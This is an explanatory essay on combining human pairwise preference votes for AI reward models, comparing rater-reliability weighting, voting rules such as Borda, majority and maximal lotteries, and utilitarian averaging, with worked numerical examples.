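$$P_r(x \text{ over } y)=\sigma\big(\beta_r(u_x-u_y)\big)$$

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use this model with β always above zero. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows how hard one vote for *x* over *y* pulls their scores apart:

$$\beta_r\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta_r(u_x-u_y)\big)\big]$$

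When the two scores are equal, the pull is β/2, so a rater with β = 2 pulls four times as hard as one with β = 0.5. (Steadier raters already have more influence in a pooled fit, and this adds an explicit weight on top.) The same vote also changes the rater's own β, at the rate

$$(u_x-u_y)\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta_r(u_x-u_y)\big)\big]$$

This is positive if the rater chose the option that currently has the higher score and negative otherwise. The algorithm starts with every β at 1 and every score at 0, then adjusts the scores and the βs in turn until both stop changing. Raters gain weight by agreeing with the current scores, and their extra weight then moves the scores further toward their preferences.

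The crowdsourcing model CrowdBT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead estimates η, the chance that a rater reports the true order of a pair. If *d* is the score gap *u_x* − *u_y*, then

$$P_r(x \text{ over } y)=\eta_r\,\sigma(d)+(1-\eta_r)\,\sigma(-d)$$

With η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When two scores are equal, a vote changes them 2η − 1 times as much as a perfect rater's vote would. The effect is half as large at η = 0.75 and zero at η = 0.5. At η = 0.25 it is minus one half, so a vote for *x* raises the score of *y*. Chen and colleagues describe raters with η near zero as malicious or poorly informed, and present "automatically correcting" their answers as an advantage of the model. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan,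 2018) similarly estimates each rater's "probability of flipping" the true order.

CrowdBT also discounts votes that go against a settled ranking, even from good raters. If a rater with η = 0.9 votes for an option that currently scores 4 points lower, that vote has about an eighth of the influence on the scores that it would have at η = 1, because under the model the vote is most likely a mistake.

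Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between solving for the scores with every η fixed and solving for every η with the scores fixed. They recommend starting with η = 1 for everyone, which makes the first pass an ordinary pooled fit apart from a small penalty on large scores.

BBQ, a newer model introduced by Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, never counts a vote as evidence for the opposite choice. In this model, a rater makes an informed choice with probability *q* and otherwise flips a coin, which is algebraically the same as CrowdBT with η restricted to between 0.5 and 1. Each round of fitting estimates the chance that each vote was informed and uses it as the vote's weight. For a rater with *q* = 0.8, a vote gets a weight of 0.88 if the current scores gave it a 90% probability, and 0.44 if they gave it 10%.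 The rater's new *q* is the average of these weights, adjusted by a prior, and the new scores come from the weighted votes.

### How well the weighting works

Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on a task with known answers. On a crowdsourcing site, 624 people cast 12,728 votes comparing the reading difficulty of 491 documents that already had grade levels from 1 to 12. With the best setting for each method, the plain Bradley–Terry fit ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly and CrowdBT ordered 69.8% correctly. Taking the majority's answer on each pair before fitting gave 67.0%, so discarding minority votes made the ranking slightly less accurate even though there was a right answer.

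The gains are larger when many raters are careless. Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of 28 image-compression systems from raters, only some of whom had passed checks of their eyesight and screens. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and recorded how often each method picked the system at the top of an official leaderboard.

| Raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
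| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The methods recovered the whole ranking about equally well, and with all raters each had a correlation of 0.92 with the leaderboard. On more than 100,000 comparisons of language models, BBQ found the top model 98.5% of the time, plain Bradley–Terry 97.4% and CrowdBT 82.7%, so estimating raters' reliability badly can be worse than ignoring it. Two authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

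For most of their other datasets, Aczel and colleagues had no outside standard and used the ranking from the full data instead. That tests whether a method gives stable results, but not whether it treats a dissenting group fairly. They also found that raters who agreed more with the final ranking got higher estimates of their quality, with a correlation of 0.72 among the unscreened raters, and presented this as validation. But the fitting procedure rewards agreement, so some correlation is inevitable.

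Xie and colleagues prove more generally that when raters differ in consistency, estimating each person's β gives more precise scores than assuming everyone is equally consistent. The proof assumes that all raters share one set of true scores. Their full method uses the resulting ranking to correct a predictive model's scores, and they report better accuracy than from human votes or the model alone. They limit the method to assessments that have a true answer in principle. When couriers disagree about how hard a delivery route is, for instance, the authors attribute the disagreement to differences in expertise rather than preferences.

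### A coherent minority

Now suppose the raters do have different preferences. In a large group, 70% of raters give options A, B and C latent scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other 30% give them −2, 0 and 2. All raters are equally careful (β = 1) and vote many times on every pair.

CrowdBT can fit these votes perfectly. A minority rater picks A over B with probability σ(−2), the same as a rater with the majority's scores and η = 0. The fit therefore gives the majority η = 1 and the minority η = 0, and it learns scores of 2, 0 and −2. It then counts a minority vote for C over A as a vote for A over C, and a developer who checked the model's predictions would not notice, because the predictions match the votes.

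The consistency model and BBQ don't allow negative weights, so with enough votes they push the minority's weight to zero. The learned scores are the same (if the majority's β sets the unit). Suppose a language model starts out giving each option equally often and then undergoes idealised training on these scores, with optimisation strength *k* = 1:

| Scores used for training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
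| Pooled fit | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Any of the three reliability-weighted fits | 87% | 12% | 2% |

The majority's favourite comes first with either a pooled fit or reliability weights. The minority's votes narrow the favourite's lead in the pooled fit, but with reliability weights they either have no influence or count for the other side.

Nothing in the votes shows that the majority is right. In CrowdBT, reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well if the 30% are right and the 70% have everything backwards. The algorithm arrives at the majority's version because it starts from the assumption that everyone is reliable.

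In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the results depended heavily on that starting value. When the average rater was right only a third of the time, starting from η = 1 put 10.9% of pairs in the right order, while starting from each rater's accuracy on five pairs with known answers put 89.7% in the right order. With even less accurate raters, the figures were 12.2% and 87.8%. These add up to 100%, as one would expect if the two starting values led to opposite rankings.

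The smaller group can also become the standard. Suppose the 70% have only mild preferences, with scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, while the 30% have the same scores as before. The majority's votes are now close to random, and the minority's are easy to predict. The best fit of the consistency model treats the minority's order as the truth and gives the 70% a weight of zero. Influence goes to whichever group's votes provide more evidence of a consistent ranking, which depends on the group's size and how consistently it votes.

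Some methods exclude this case by assumption. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the ranking that agrees with the most votes, as Kemeny's rule does, and allow raters to differ widely in how they make mistakes. They report that their method beats existing ones in simulations with varied raters and uneven comparisons. But their proof that it finds the true ranking assumes that every rater is more likely than not to order each pair correctly, so nobody can have a settled preference for the opposite order. That assumption is hard to believe for people's preferences among kinds of sushi, one of the paper's applications.

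### Measuring reliability without the majority

A defender of reliability weighting can reply that these failures come from judging raters against the consensus. Developers can instead include gold-standard questions, whose answers they already know, or ask the same question twice. In the example above, raters in either group give the same answer twice about 79% of the time when comparing A with B. A developer who set weights by self-consistency would therefore weight both groups equally and give less weight to people who clicked at random.

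This is a good reply to the worry about carelessness, but gold-standard questions also favor whoever supplies the answers. If the designers write them, the raters who count are those who agree with the designers, which is fine for extension but not for representing the public. Chen and colleagues suggest that without experts, a developer can treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. This rule can favor the majority. Suppose eleven people judge a pair on which the population has a firm 70–30 split. There is an 11% chance that at least ten of them side with the majority, in which case the pair becomes a test that minority raters fail. The chance that at least ten side with the minority is about 1 in 20,000.

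A safer choice is a question that almost nobody disputes. In the kidney survey, the fitted weights imply that 99.7% of votes would favour a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks over a 70-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. Someone who chooses the older patient may well be careless. But passing this test doesn't show whether a rater is right to hold heavy drinking against a younger patient, because careful people disagree about that.

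Repeating a question tests whether a rater is consistent, but consistency doesn't prove accuracy, even when there is a fact to get right. A rater who misread the instructions can give the same wrong answer every time.

In the 70–30 example, both groups would pass any fair test of care. With equal weights, the developer gets the same 50%, 31% and 19% as in the pooled fit. The minority's votes count again, but the error view now gives no reason to accept that result, since no rater has made more mistakes than any other.

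## The view that every vote counts equally and a voting rule should decide

When careful raters want different things, there may be no right answer to find, but a developer still has to combine their votes somehow. Social choice theory is the study of how to do this. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should draw on it and choose their voting rule deliberately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, give the underlying reason. Fitting shared scores makes sense if everyone is estimating the same truth, but people can legitimately disagree about how an AI system should behave because they have different values or priorities. They therefore judge a rule by the principles it satisfies, which the field calls axioms. Four of them come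 up repeatedly below:

- Anonymity: if two raters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- Condorcet consistency: an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote comes first.
- Independence: the order of two options depends only on how raters compare those two.

Anonymity is the precise sense in which every vote counts equally. It rules out the reliability weights that proponents of the error view recommend. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should always apply, because some raters have more experience than others.

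No rule can satisfy every attractive axiom. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options, a rule that always produces a ranking and satisfies both unanimity and independence must be a dictatorship, in which one rater's preferences always prevail. The usual way out is to relax independence, and there are many ways to do that. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

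| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Borda's rule puts Z first, with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, X's win over Y, which leaves Y first.

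All three rules treat the voters equally, but each picks a different winner. A developer who had already seen these votes could get any of the three winners by choosing the rule that picks it, so an open choice of rule would have to come before the votes. Someone also has to choose the rule, and the axioms don't determine who.

### Borda against majority rule

In the earlier five-rater example, three raters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Borda's rule picks B, although A beats each alternative by three votes to two.

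A defender of Borda can point out that B is first or second on every ballot, while two of the five raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues, citing the economist Eric Maskin among others, describe the Borda winner as a consensus choice and say the rule penalises polarising options. The 23 voters fit this description, since only four of them put Z last, against eight for Y and eleven for X. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, there is some reason to avoid one that 40% of people like least.

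Borda doesn't always select the compromise, though. Suppose 70% of raters rank A over B over C, and 30% rank C over B over A. Nobody ranks B last, but its average win rate is 0.5 and A's is 0.7, so A wins even though 30% of raters rank it last. When two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the larger group's favourite always wins. In the five-rater example the two rankings weren't exact opposites, which is why B could win.

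Even when Borda picks the compromise, the result may be dull. Halpern and colleagues report a classic criticism that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want an alignment method to return the majority's favourite when there is one. They also object to Borda because B wins only when C is on the list. But majority rules break independence too. With the 23 voters, ranked pairs chooses Y, but if Z were withdrawn, X would beat Y by 12 to 11. The more precise objection is that Borda lets a third option change the winner even when one option beats all the others.

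Whether that is a fault depends on what C's position on the ballots means. Borda treats the two-place gap between B and A on the minority's ballots as a sign that its members care more about the choice. That could be true if C is a natural midpoint between A and B. But if C is a poor answer that happened to be in the dataset, its position is weak evidence of how strongly anyone feels.

### Majority labels

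A developer who keeps only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the value function replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because it puts the majority winner first whenever one exists.

With the five raters, that is A. The majority labels contradict four of the 15 votes, two for B over A and two for C over A. All four came from the same two people, whose only other votes were for B over C, on which everyone agreed. The other three raters alone would have produced the same labels, so the developer would have learned the same ranking if the two had never taken part.

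Losses are spread more evenly when different people are in the minority on different pairs. Among the 23 voters, the majority labels override 11 votes on one pair, 10 on another and 8 on the third, and every voter is on the losing side at least once. The method most disadvantages a minority that repeatedly disagrees with the same majority.

Majority labeling discards the size of each majority, so a 3–2 result and a 5–0 result produce the same label. If response A wins all its comparisons, nothing in the labels limits how far its score can rise above the others. The gap then depends on the penalty for large scores or on when training stops. A language model trained on those scores could end up giving A almost every time, even if A's wins depended on a single vote.

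Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many axioms. In most datasets, at most one person labels each pair, so every labeled pair has a one-sided result. If one response wins all its comparisons in the data, the fitted reward model ranks it first.

That is true of the labels, but a single rater is a poor guide to the majority. Take a large population split 60–40 between the two rankings in the five-rater example, and draw new raters at random for each of the three pairs:

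| Raters per pair | A wins both its contests | B wins both its contests | The labels form a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

With one rater per pair, B is the most likely winner, even though most of the population ranks A above B. Keeping just the majority's choice for each pair reliably favours the population's majority winner only if many people judge each pair, which is expensive.

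Conitzer and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which a jury of raters ranks the same set of responses, a voting rule set in advance merges their rankings into one, and the reward model is trained on the merged ranking. The developer then has to choose the rule explicitly, instead of getting one by default from the fitting procedure.

### Voting strategically

Under Borda's rule, the three raters who prefer A can make it win by falsely ranking C above B. Only two of them need to lie, because if the third votes honestly, A still has six wins against five for B and four for C.

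The other two raters can retaliate. If they expect the three to bury B, they can report C over B over A. C then wins with an average win rate of 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The two prefer this result to A, which they like least. But the group ends up with C even though all five raters actually prefer B to C.

Majority rule is safer in this example. A wins both its contests with three honest votes, and the other two voters can't change that whatever they report. But majority rules can also reward dishonesty. Among the 23 voters, ranked pairs chooses Y. If the two who honestly rank Z over Y over X instead report Z over X over Y, X beats Y by 14 to 9, and Y's win over Z becomes the narrowest result in the circle. Ranked pairs drops that result, so Z, the favourite of the two who lied, comes first.

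In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may find it harder to manipulate a rule if they don't know how others will vote or which rule the developer will use. They compare relying on this lack of knowledge to relying on secrecy for computer security.

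One way to prevent strategic misreporting is to ask people for numerical ratings and use the median. In one example, three people rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others give it a 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Someone whose true rating is below the median can only move it by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from what they want. The median is therefore strategy-proof, as long as each person wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. Pairwise votes over a varied set of responses don't provide a single scale like this.

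Another approach is to train a rule to discourage lying. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe work on auctions in which a neural network sets the outcome and the developer penalises it for the most that any bidder could gain by misreporting. The developer uses a search procedure to estimate that gain. A weak search underestimates it, so an auction can seem safe during training even though a bidder with a better strategy could still gain by lying. They list incentive guarantees and resistance to manipulation among the field's open problems.

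Raters' incentive to misreport their preferences depends on who they are. A paid worker who judges a few hundred pairs of chatbot responses has little to gain from lying. An organised group that expects its feedback to shape the chatbot's answers on a political question has more reason to lie. Under Borda's rule, the group can easily work out that ranking the strongest rival to its preferred answer last can help that answer win.

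### Losing a unanimous vote

The standard voting rules all satisfy unanimity, but the theorem of Ge and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that a reward model can violate it if its scores are a weighted sum of features. This linear model approximates one common design, in which a language model turns each response into a list of numbers and a final layer adds them up with learned weights.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Chatbot responses differ in detail and warmth. Three of five raters value detail and warmth equally, while the other two want less detail and don't care about warmth. Each rater always votes for the response they score higher. In half the pairs in the dataset, the first response has one more unit of detail than the second, and in the other half it has one more unit of both detail and warmth. The developer then uses the fitted weights to compare two new responses,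 *x* and *y*, where *x* is less detailed but much warmer.

| First response compared with the second | Detail | Warmth | Raters who prefer the first | Fit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data: more detailed | +1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| In the data: more detailed and warmer | +1 | +1 | 60% | 60% |
| New pair: *x* against *y* | −1 | +2 | 100% | 40% |

Every rater prefers *x* to *y*, but the fitted value function ranks *y* higher. Three of the raters prefer *x* because it gives them two more units of warmth for one less unit of detail, and the other two prefer it because it has less detail.

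The fitted weights are 0.405 for detail and zero for warmth. They reproduce the training votes perfectly, so a developer checking the fit would find nothing wrong. Warmth gets no weight because adding it never changed a vote. The three raters who like warmth were already voting for the more detailed response, and each had only one vote.

Adding a few comparisons like *x* against *y* would fix this. The fit ranks *x* higher once such pairs make up more than about 0.7% of the data. Below that share, the two common kinds of pair almost entirely determine the weights, because the mistake on the rare pair adds too little to the total loss to change them.

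Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger than this example because it applies even when every rater ranks every option and every pair counts equally. Their construction has three well-separated options and a near-copy of each. Comparing two of the well-separated options therefore gives four almost identical pairs, while each option is compared with its own copy only once. All raters agree on one of the copy pairs, but the repeated comparisons outweigh that agreement. The result covers a broad family of training objectives, including the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

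In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) trace the problem to a limit on the total weight the fit can give to features. If all raters agreed on everything, the fit could keep increasing its weights until every pair was in the right order. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that some votes contradict. The fit therefore puts most of its limited weight on differences that are large or common in the data.

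Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with two more flexible kinds of model: polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded weights. Their polynomial example needs more options as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. This is consistent with the earlier result that a model that can score each option independently never breaks unanimity.

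Fitting to majority labels doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that it recovers the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. But when no set of weights can match every majority preference, the fitted ranking must contradict at least one, and the labels don't distinguish unanimous majorities from narrow ones. They prove that any rule for linear scores that uses only the direction of each majority can contradict a unanimous preference.

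The proposed remedy adds unanimity as a constraint. The procedure considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Among the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority, then fills each later place in the same way. It returns the majority's ranking when some set of weights can produce it. In the detail-and-warmth example, three of the five raters have identical preferences, so the procedure would return their ranking in full. The other two get *x* above *y*, which all five prefer, but lose wherever they disagree with the three.

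The procedure also needs a fixed list of options and good estimates of which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues present it as theory and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under further assumptions, that ordinary fitting of a linear model satisfies unanimity if the compared responses differ equally in every direction and by the same amount. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by collecting or weighting comparisons more evenly. Even then, the fit can still contradict the majority's ranking.

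Hollender and Kraiczy concede that unanimous agreement among raters becomes unlikely as the group grows. They argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that an AI system applies to pairs of responses. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more harmful. With human raters, the more practical worry is that if a linear fit can reverse a unanimous preference, it can also reverse one shared by 95% of them.

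### Near-duplicate options

An option's Borda score is an average over the other options, so it changes when some of those options appear in several versions. Suppose the five raters also judge paraphrases of A and split evenly when they compare one version with another.

| Versions of A | Average win rate of each version | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
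| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

With four versions of A, A overtakes B, although no rater has changed their mind. Both win rates fall, but B's falls faster because it loses to every version of A. Adding a second version of C helps B instead, again with no change in preferences. Every rater prefers B to both versions of C, so B's average win rate rises to 0.80, while A's stays at 0.60.

When people vote only for their favourite, copies can hurt an option by dividing its supporters, whereas under Borda they helped A. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, the 52% may split into 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

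Near-identical candidates are rare in elections but common among a language model's responses, which often paraphrase one another. If a model tends to give one answer to a question, a sample of its responses will contain many versions of that answer, and the learned scores will partly reflect that tendency.

Ariel Procaccia and co-authors propose a repair in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They require that when a near-copy of a response is added to the dataset, it gets almost the same score as the original and the scores of all the other options barely change. The standard fit fails this test. Their alternative gives each response a weight based on how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so four paraphrases of the same answer share roughly the weight that one would have alone. The fit then multiplies each comparison by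 the weights of the two responses in it.

If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the weights put B back in first place however many versions of A there are. But they cannot satisfy the majoritarians, because they only stop copies from changing the winner, and a new and different option like C still can.

Procaccia and co-authors prove that their method passes the test as long as similar responses get similar votes. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" could count as near-copies on a crude measure, which would reduce the weight of both.

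### Majority cycles and lotteries

Majority rule has a problem when no option beats all the others. In the simplest case, one rater ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a majority cycle.

No set of scores can represent this cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two-thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the three gaps would have to add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. A pooled fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts an even split on each pair.

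Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model can make this worse. A model that cannot tell B from C has no cycle to represent. Once it can, it captures more of what raters respond to, but it must also represent comparisons that no single score can fit. In their experiments on synthetic and real preference data, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Cycles may be common in large sets of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if another response beats all of them.

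When there is a cycle at the top, any fixed choice goes against a majority. Among the 23 voters, 15 would rather have Z than X, 13 would rather have Y than Z, and 12 would rather have X than Y. A maximal lottery avoids a fixed choice by picking at random, with probabilities such that no other option or lottery beats it on average. To compute it, take the margin of each majority: X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3, and Z beats X by 7. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

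| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3/11 (27%) |
| Y | 7 | 7/11 (64%) |
| Z | 1 | 1/11 (9%) |

Always choosing Z would do no better than the lottery. Z beats X by 7 votes and loses to Y by 3, and the lottery picks X with probability 3/11 and Y with probability 7/11, so Z's expected margin against the lottery is 7 × 3/11 − 3 × 7/11 = 0. The same calculation gives zero for X and Y. Z is Borda's first choice, yet it gets the smallest probability in the lottery because it beats only X, which barely beats Y.

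If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always chooses it. With the five raters, it always chooses A, and withdrawing C changes nothing. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this as an important advantage over RLHF and say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence in a probabilistic sense. Withdrawing an option that the lottery never picks leaves the probabilities unchanged, but withdrawing Z, which it sometimes picks, would raise the probability of X from 27% to 100%.

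### Applying the lottery to a language model

A maximal lottery is also the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where two players each name an option and the payoff is the majority margin between the options. Nash learning from human feedback uses this idea to train a language model. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often raters would choose the first, instead of a reward model, which scores one response at a time. The language model then plays against versions of itself, learning to produce responses that raters would prefer to its opponent's while the opponent also improves. Training aims for an equilibrium, which is a policy whose responses would lose to any other policy's at most half the time.

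For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The equilibrium stays the same if raters who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as in ordinary RLHF, so the trained model only approximates the lottery.

They tested the idea on Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, with a prompt that asked for a favourite colour and 2,048 synthetic votes for each population. The first population had the same structure as the five raters. The model trained with RLHF almost always gave the equivalent of B, while the model trained with a Nash-style method almost always gave the equivalent of A. After the researchers removed the third colour, the RLHF model switched to A and the Nash-style model still chose A. When the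 votes formed a three-way cycle, the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour, while the Nash-style model gave each colour about a third of the time. Training followed the theory in these tests, but they used only three one-word answers and simulated voters. Predicting raters' choices between long responses that nobody has compared is much harder.

One objection to a randomized voting rule is that people don't want chance to decide. Two users could ask the same question and get opposite answers, and neither could tell that the other answer was nearly as likely. A developer asked to justify a particular response would have to say it was drawn at random.

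Defenders can reply that language models already choose their words at random, and that the lottery mixes answers only when a majority would object to any fixed one. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer will leave out something that matters to one side. They also suggest that a rule could avoid the draw by selecting several answers for the chatbot to present as a list. This works for a question about politics but not for a kidney, which only one patient can receive. Even so, a known chance of getting the kidney may be easier to accept than a certain loss caused by an arbitrary tie-break.

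The lottery is also less of a compromise than it sounds. It picks at random only when there is a cycle or an exact tie, and a small change in the votes can remove the randomness. If one of the four voters who rank X over Y over Z moved Y to the top, Y would beat X by 12 to 11, and Y's probability would rise from 64% to 100%. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the lottery always picks the first, even if the 49% care far more.

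## The view that strength of preference should count

If 51% of raters slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer another, a utilitarian will usually side with the 49%. On this view, the best option has the highest average utility, which is the mean of all raters' latent scores for it. An option that matters greatly to a few people can therefore beat one that is slightly more convenient for many.

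The college-aid chatbot shows the appeal of counting strength of preference. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, hearing less about the Pell Grant benefits the majority marginally but affects low-income students drastically. Including the information has the higher average utility, but it would lose a majority vote if raters are consistent.

### Harsanyi, Sen and a common unit

The economist John Harsanyi gave the modern case for averaging in two papers from the 1950s. In one, he asks what people would choose for their society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Someone who handles risk rationally maximises expected utility, which in this case is the average utility of everyone in the society. In the earlier 80–20 version of the grant example, this person would weigh an 80% chance of having to skip a paragraph against a 20% chance of missing out on money for college.

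The other paper contains a theorem that assumes each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Amartya Sen doubted that this supports utilitarianism, because the utilities in the theorem only summarise how people choose between gambles, which may be a poor guide to how well off they are. The theorem also does not determine the weights, and justifying equal weights requires comparing one person's utility with another's.

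Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when everyone has exact numerical utilities, if those utilities can't be compared between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) credits Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers with showing in 1977 how a utilitarian ranking can emerge once some comparison is possible. Ranking options by average utility requires a common unit, so that a gain of 1 means the same for everyone. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 10 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount.

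The comparison can also be rough. Sen's example was Nero, who supposedly played music while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire made Romans worse off overall without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with other Romans' suffering. The grant information has the higher average utility as long as each supporter cares more than four times as much as each opponent, so an estimate of between ten and a hundred times as much is precise enough.

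### Identical votes, different averages

Pairwise votes may not support even a rough comparison. Here are two sets of scores that fit the rankings in the five-rater example:

| How good a compromise B is | Three raters' scores for A, B, C | Two raters' scores for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Poor | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

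The rankings are the same in both rows, so consistent raters would cast the same votes. Majority rule therefore picks A and Borda picks B, whichever row is true. Choosing A when B is a good compromise yields only 64% of the best available average, and choosing B when it is a poor compromise yields 77%. A developer who did not know which row was true could limit the expected loss by choosing A 39% of the time and B otherwise, which yields an expected 86% of the best average in either case.

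Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any procedure that receives unlimited votes on every pair of options and always returns the same scores for the same votes, there is some population of raters for which the scores don't rank the options by average utility. The theorem covers every voting rule of this kind and every way of training a reward model on votes alone.

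In that proof, raters always vote for the option they score higher. Noisy votes contain some information about strength, because someone who barely prefers A will sometimes vote for B. Halpern and colleagues explain why this still isn't enough to recover the average score difference. If the chance of a vote for *x* rose linearly with the score difference, a rater who cared twice as much would move the win rate twice as far, and the win rate would give the average difference. With any curved relationship, including the logistic one, two populations can have the same win rate but different averages. For example, raters who are all indifferent split 50–50, and the raters in the 80–20 grant example at β = 5 split almost exactly the same way, even though the information scores 0.12 higher on average in that example.

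Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest use of the same votes. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response, for instance as a mean and a variance. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who is voting, affects the response's score. When they trained such a model only on Anthropic's helpfulness votes, the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores, compared with 77% for the harmlessness votes and 53% for both sets together. The method is useful for detecting missing information, but the estimated means depend on an assumed bell curve, and the impossibility theorem applies to them as well.

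### How much a voting rule can lose

If no rule can always find the highest average utility, rules can still be judged by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what a rule selects. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, proposed using distortion for RLHF but warned that the definition from voting theory doesn't carry over directly. The usual analysis assumes that voters rank a short list of candidates without error, whereas a reward model has to score an unlimited range of responses from noisy judgments of a few. They suggested studying what happens when votes misrepresent how much people care about each feature of a response. For instance, someone may prefer long answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more about avoiding the stereotypes.

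*Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, adapts distortion to noisy votes. The earlier limit for Borda comes from this model, which assumes a fixed list of options, scores between 0 and 1, the same β for every rater and unlimited votes. Noise helps keep distortion down in this model. With error-free ballots, Borda's distortion is infinite, and the distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. With noisy votes, the distortion of both Borda and maximal lotteries has a limit that depends only on β.

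The proof traps the logistic curve between straight lines, because averages pass through straight lines unchanged. At β = 5, every rater satisfies

$$0.49\,u_x-1.25\,u_y \;\le\; P(x \text{ over } y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,u_x-0.49\,u_y$$

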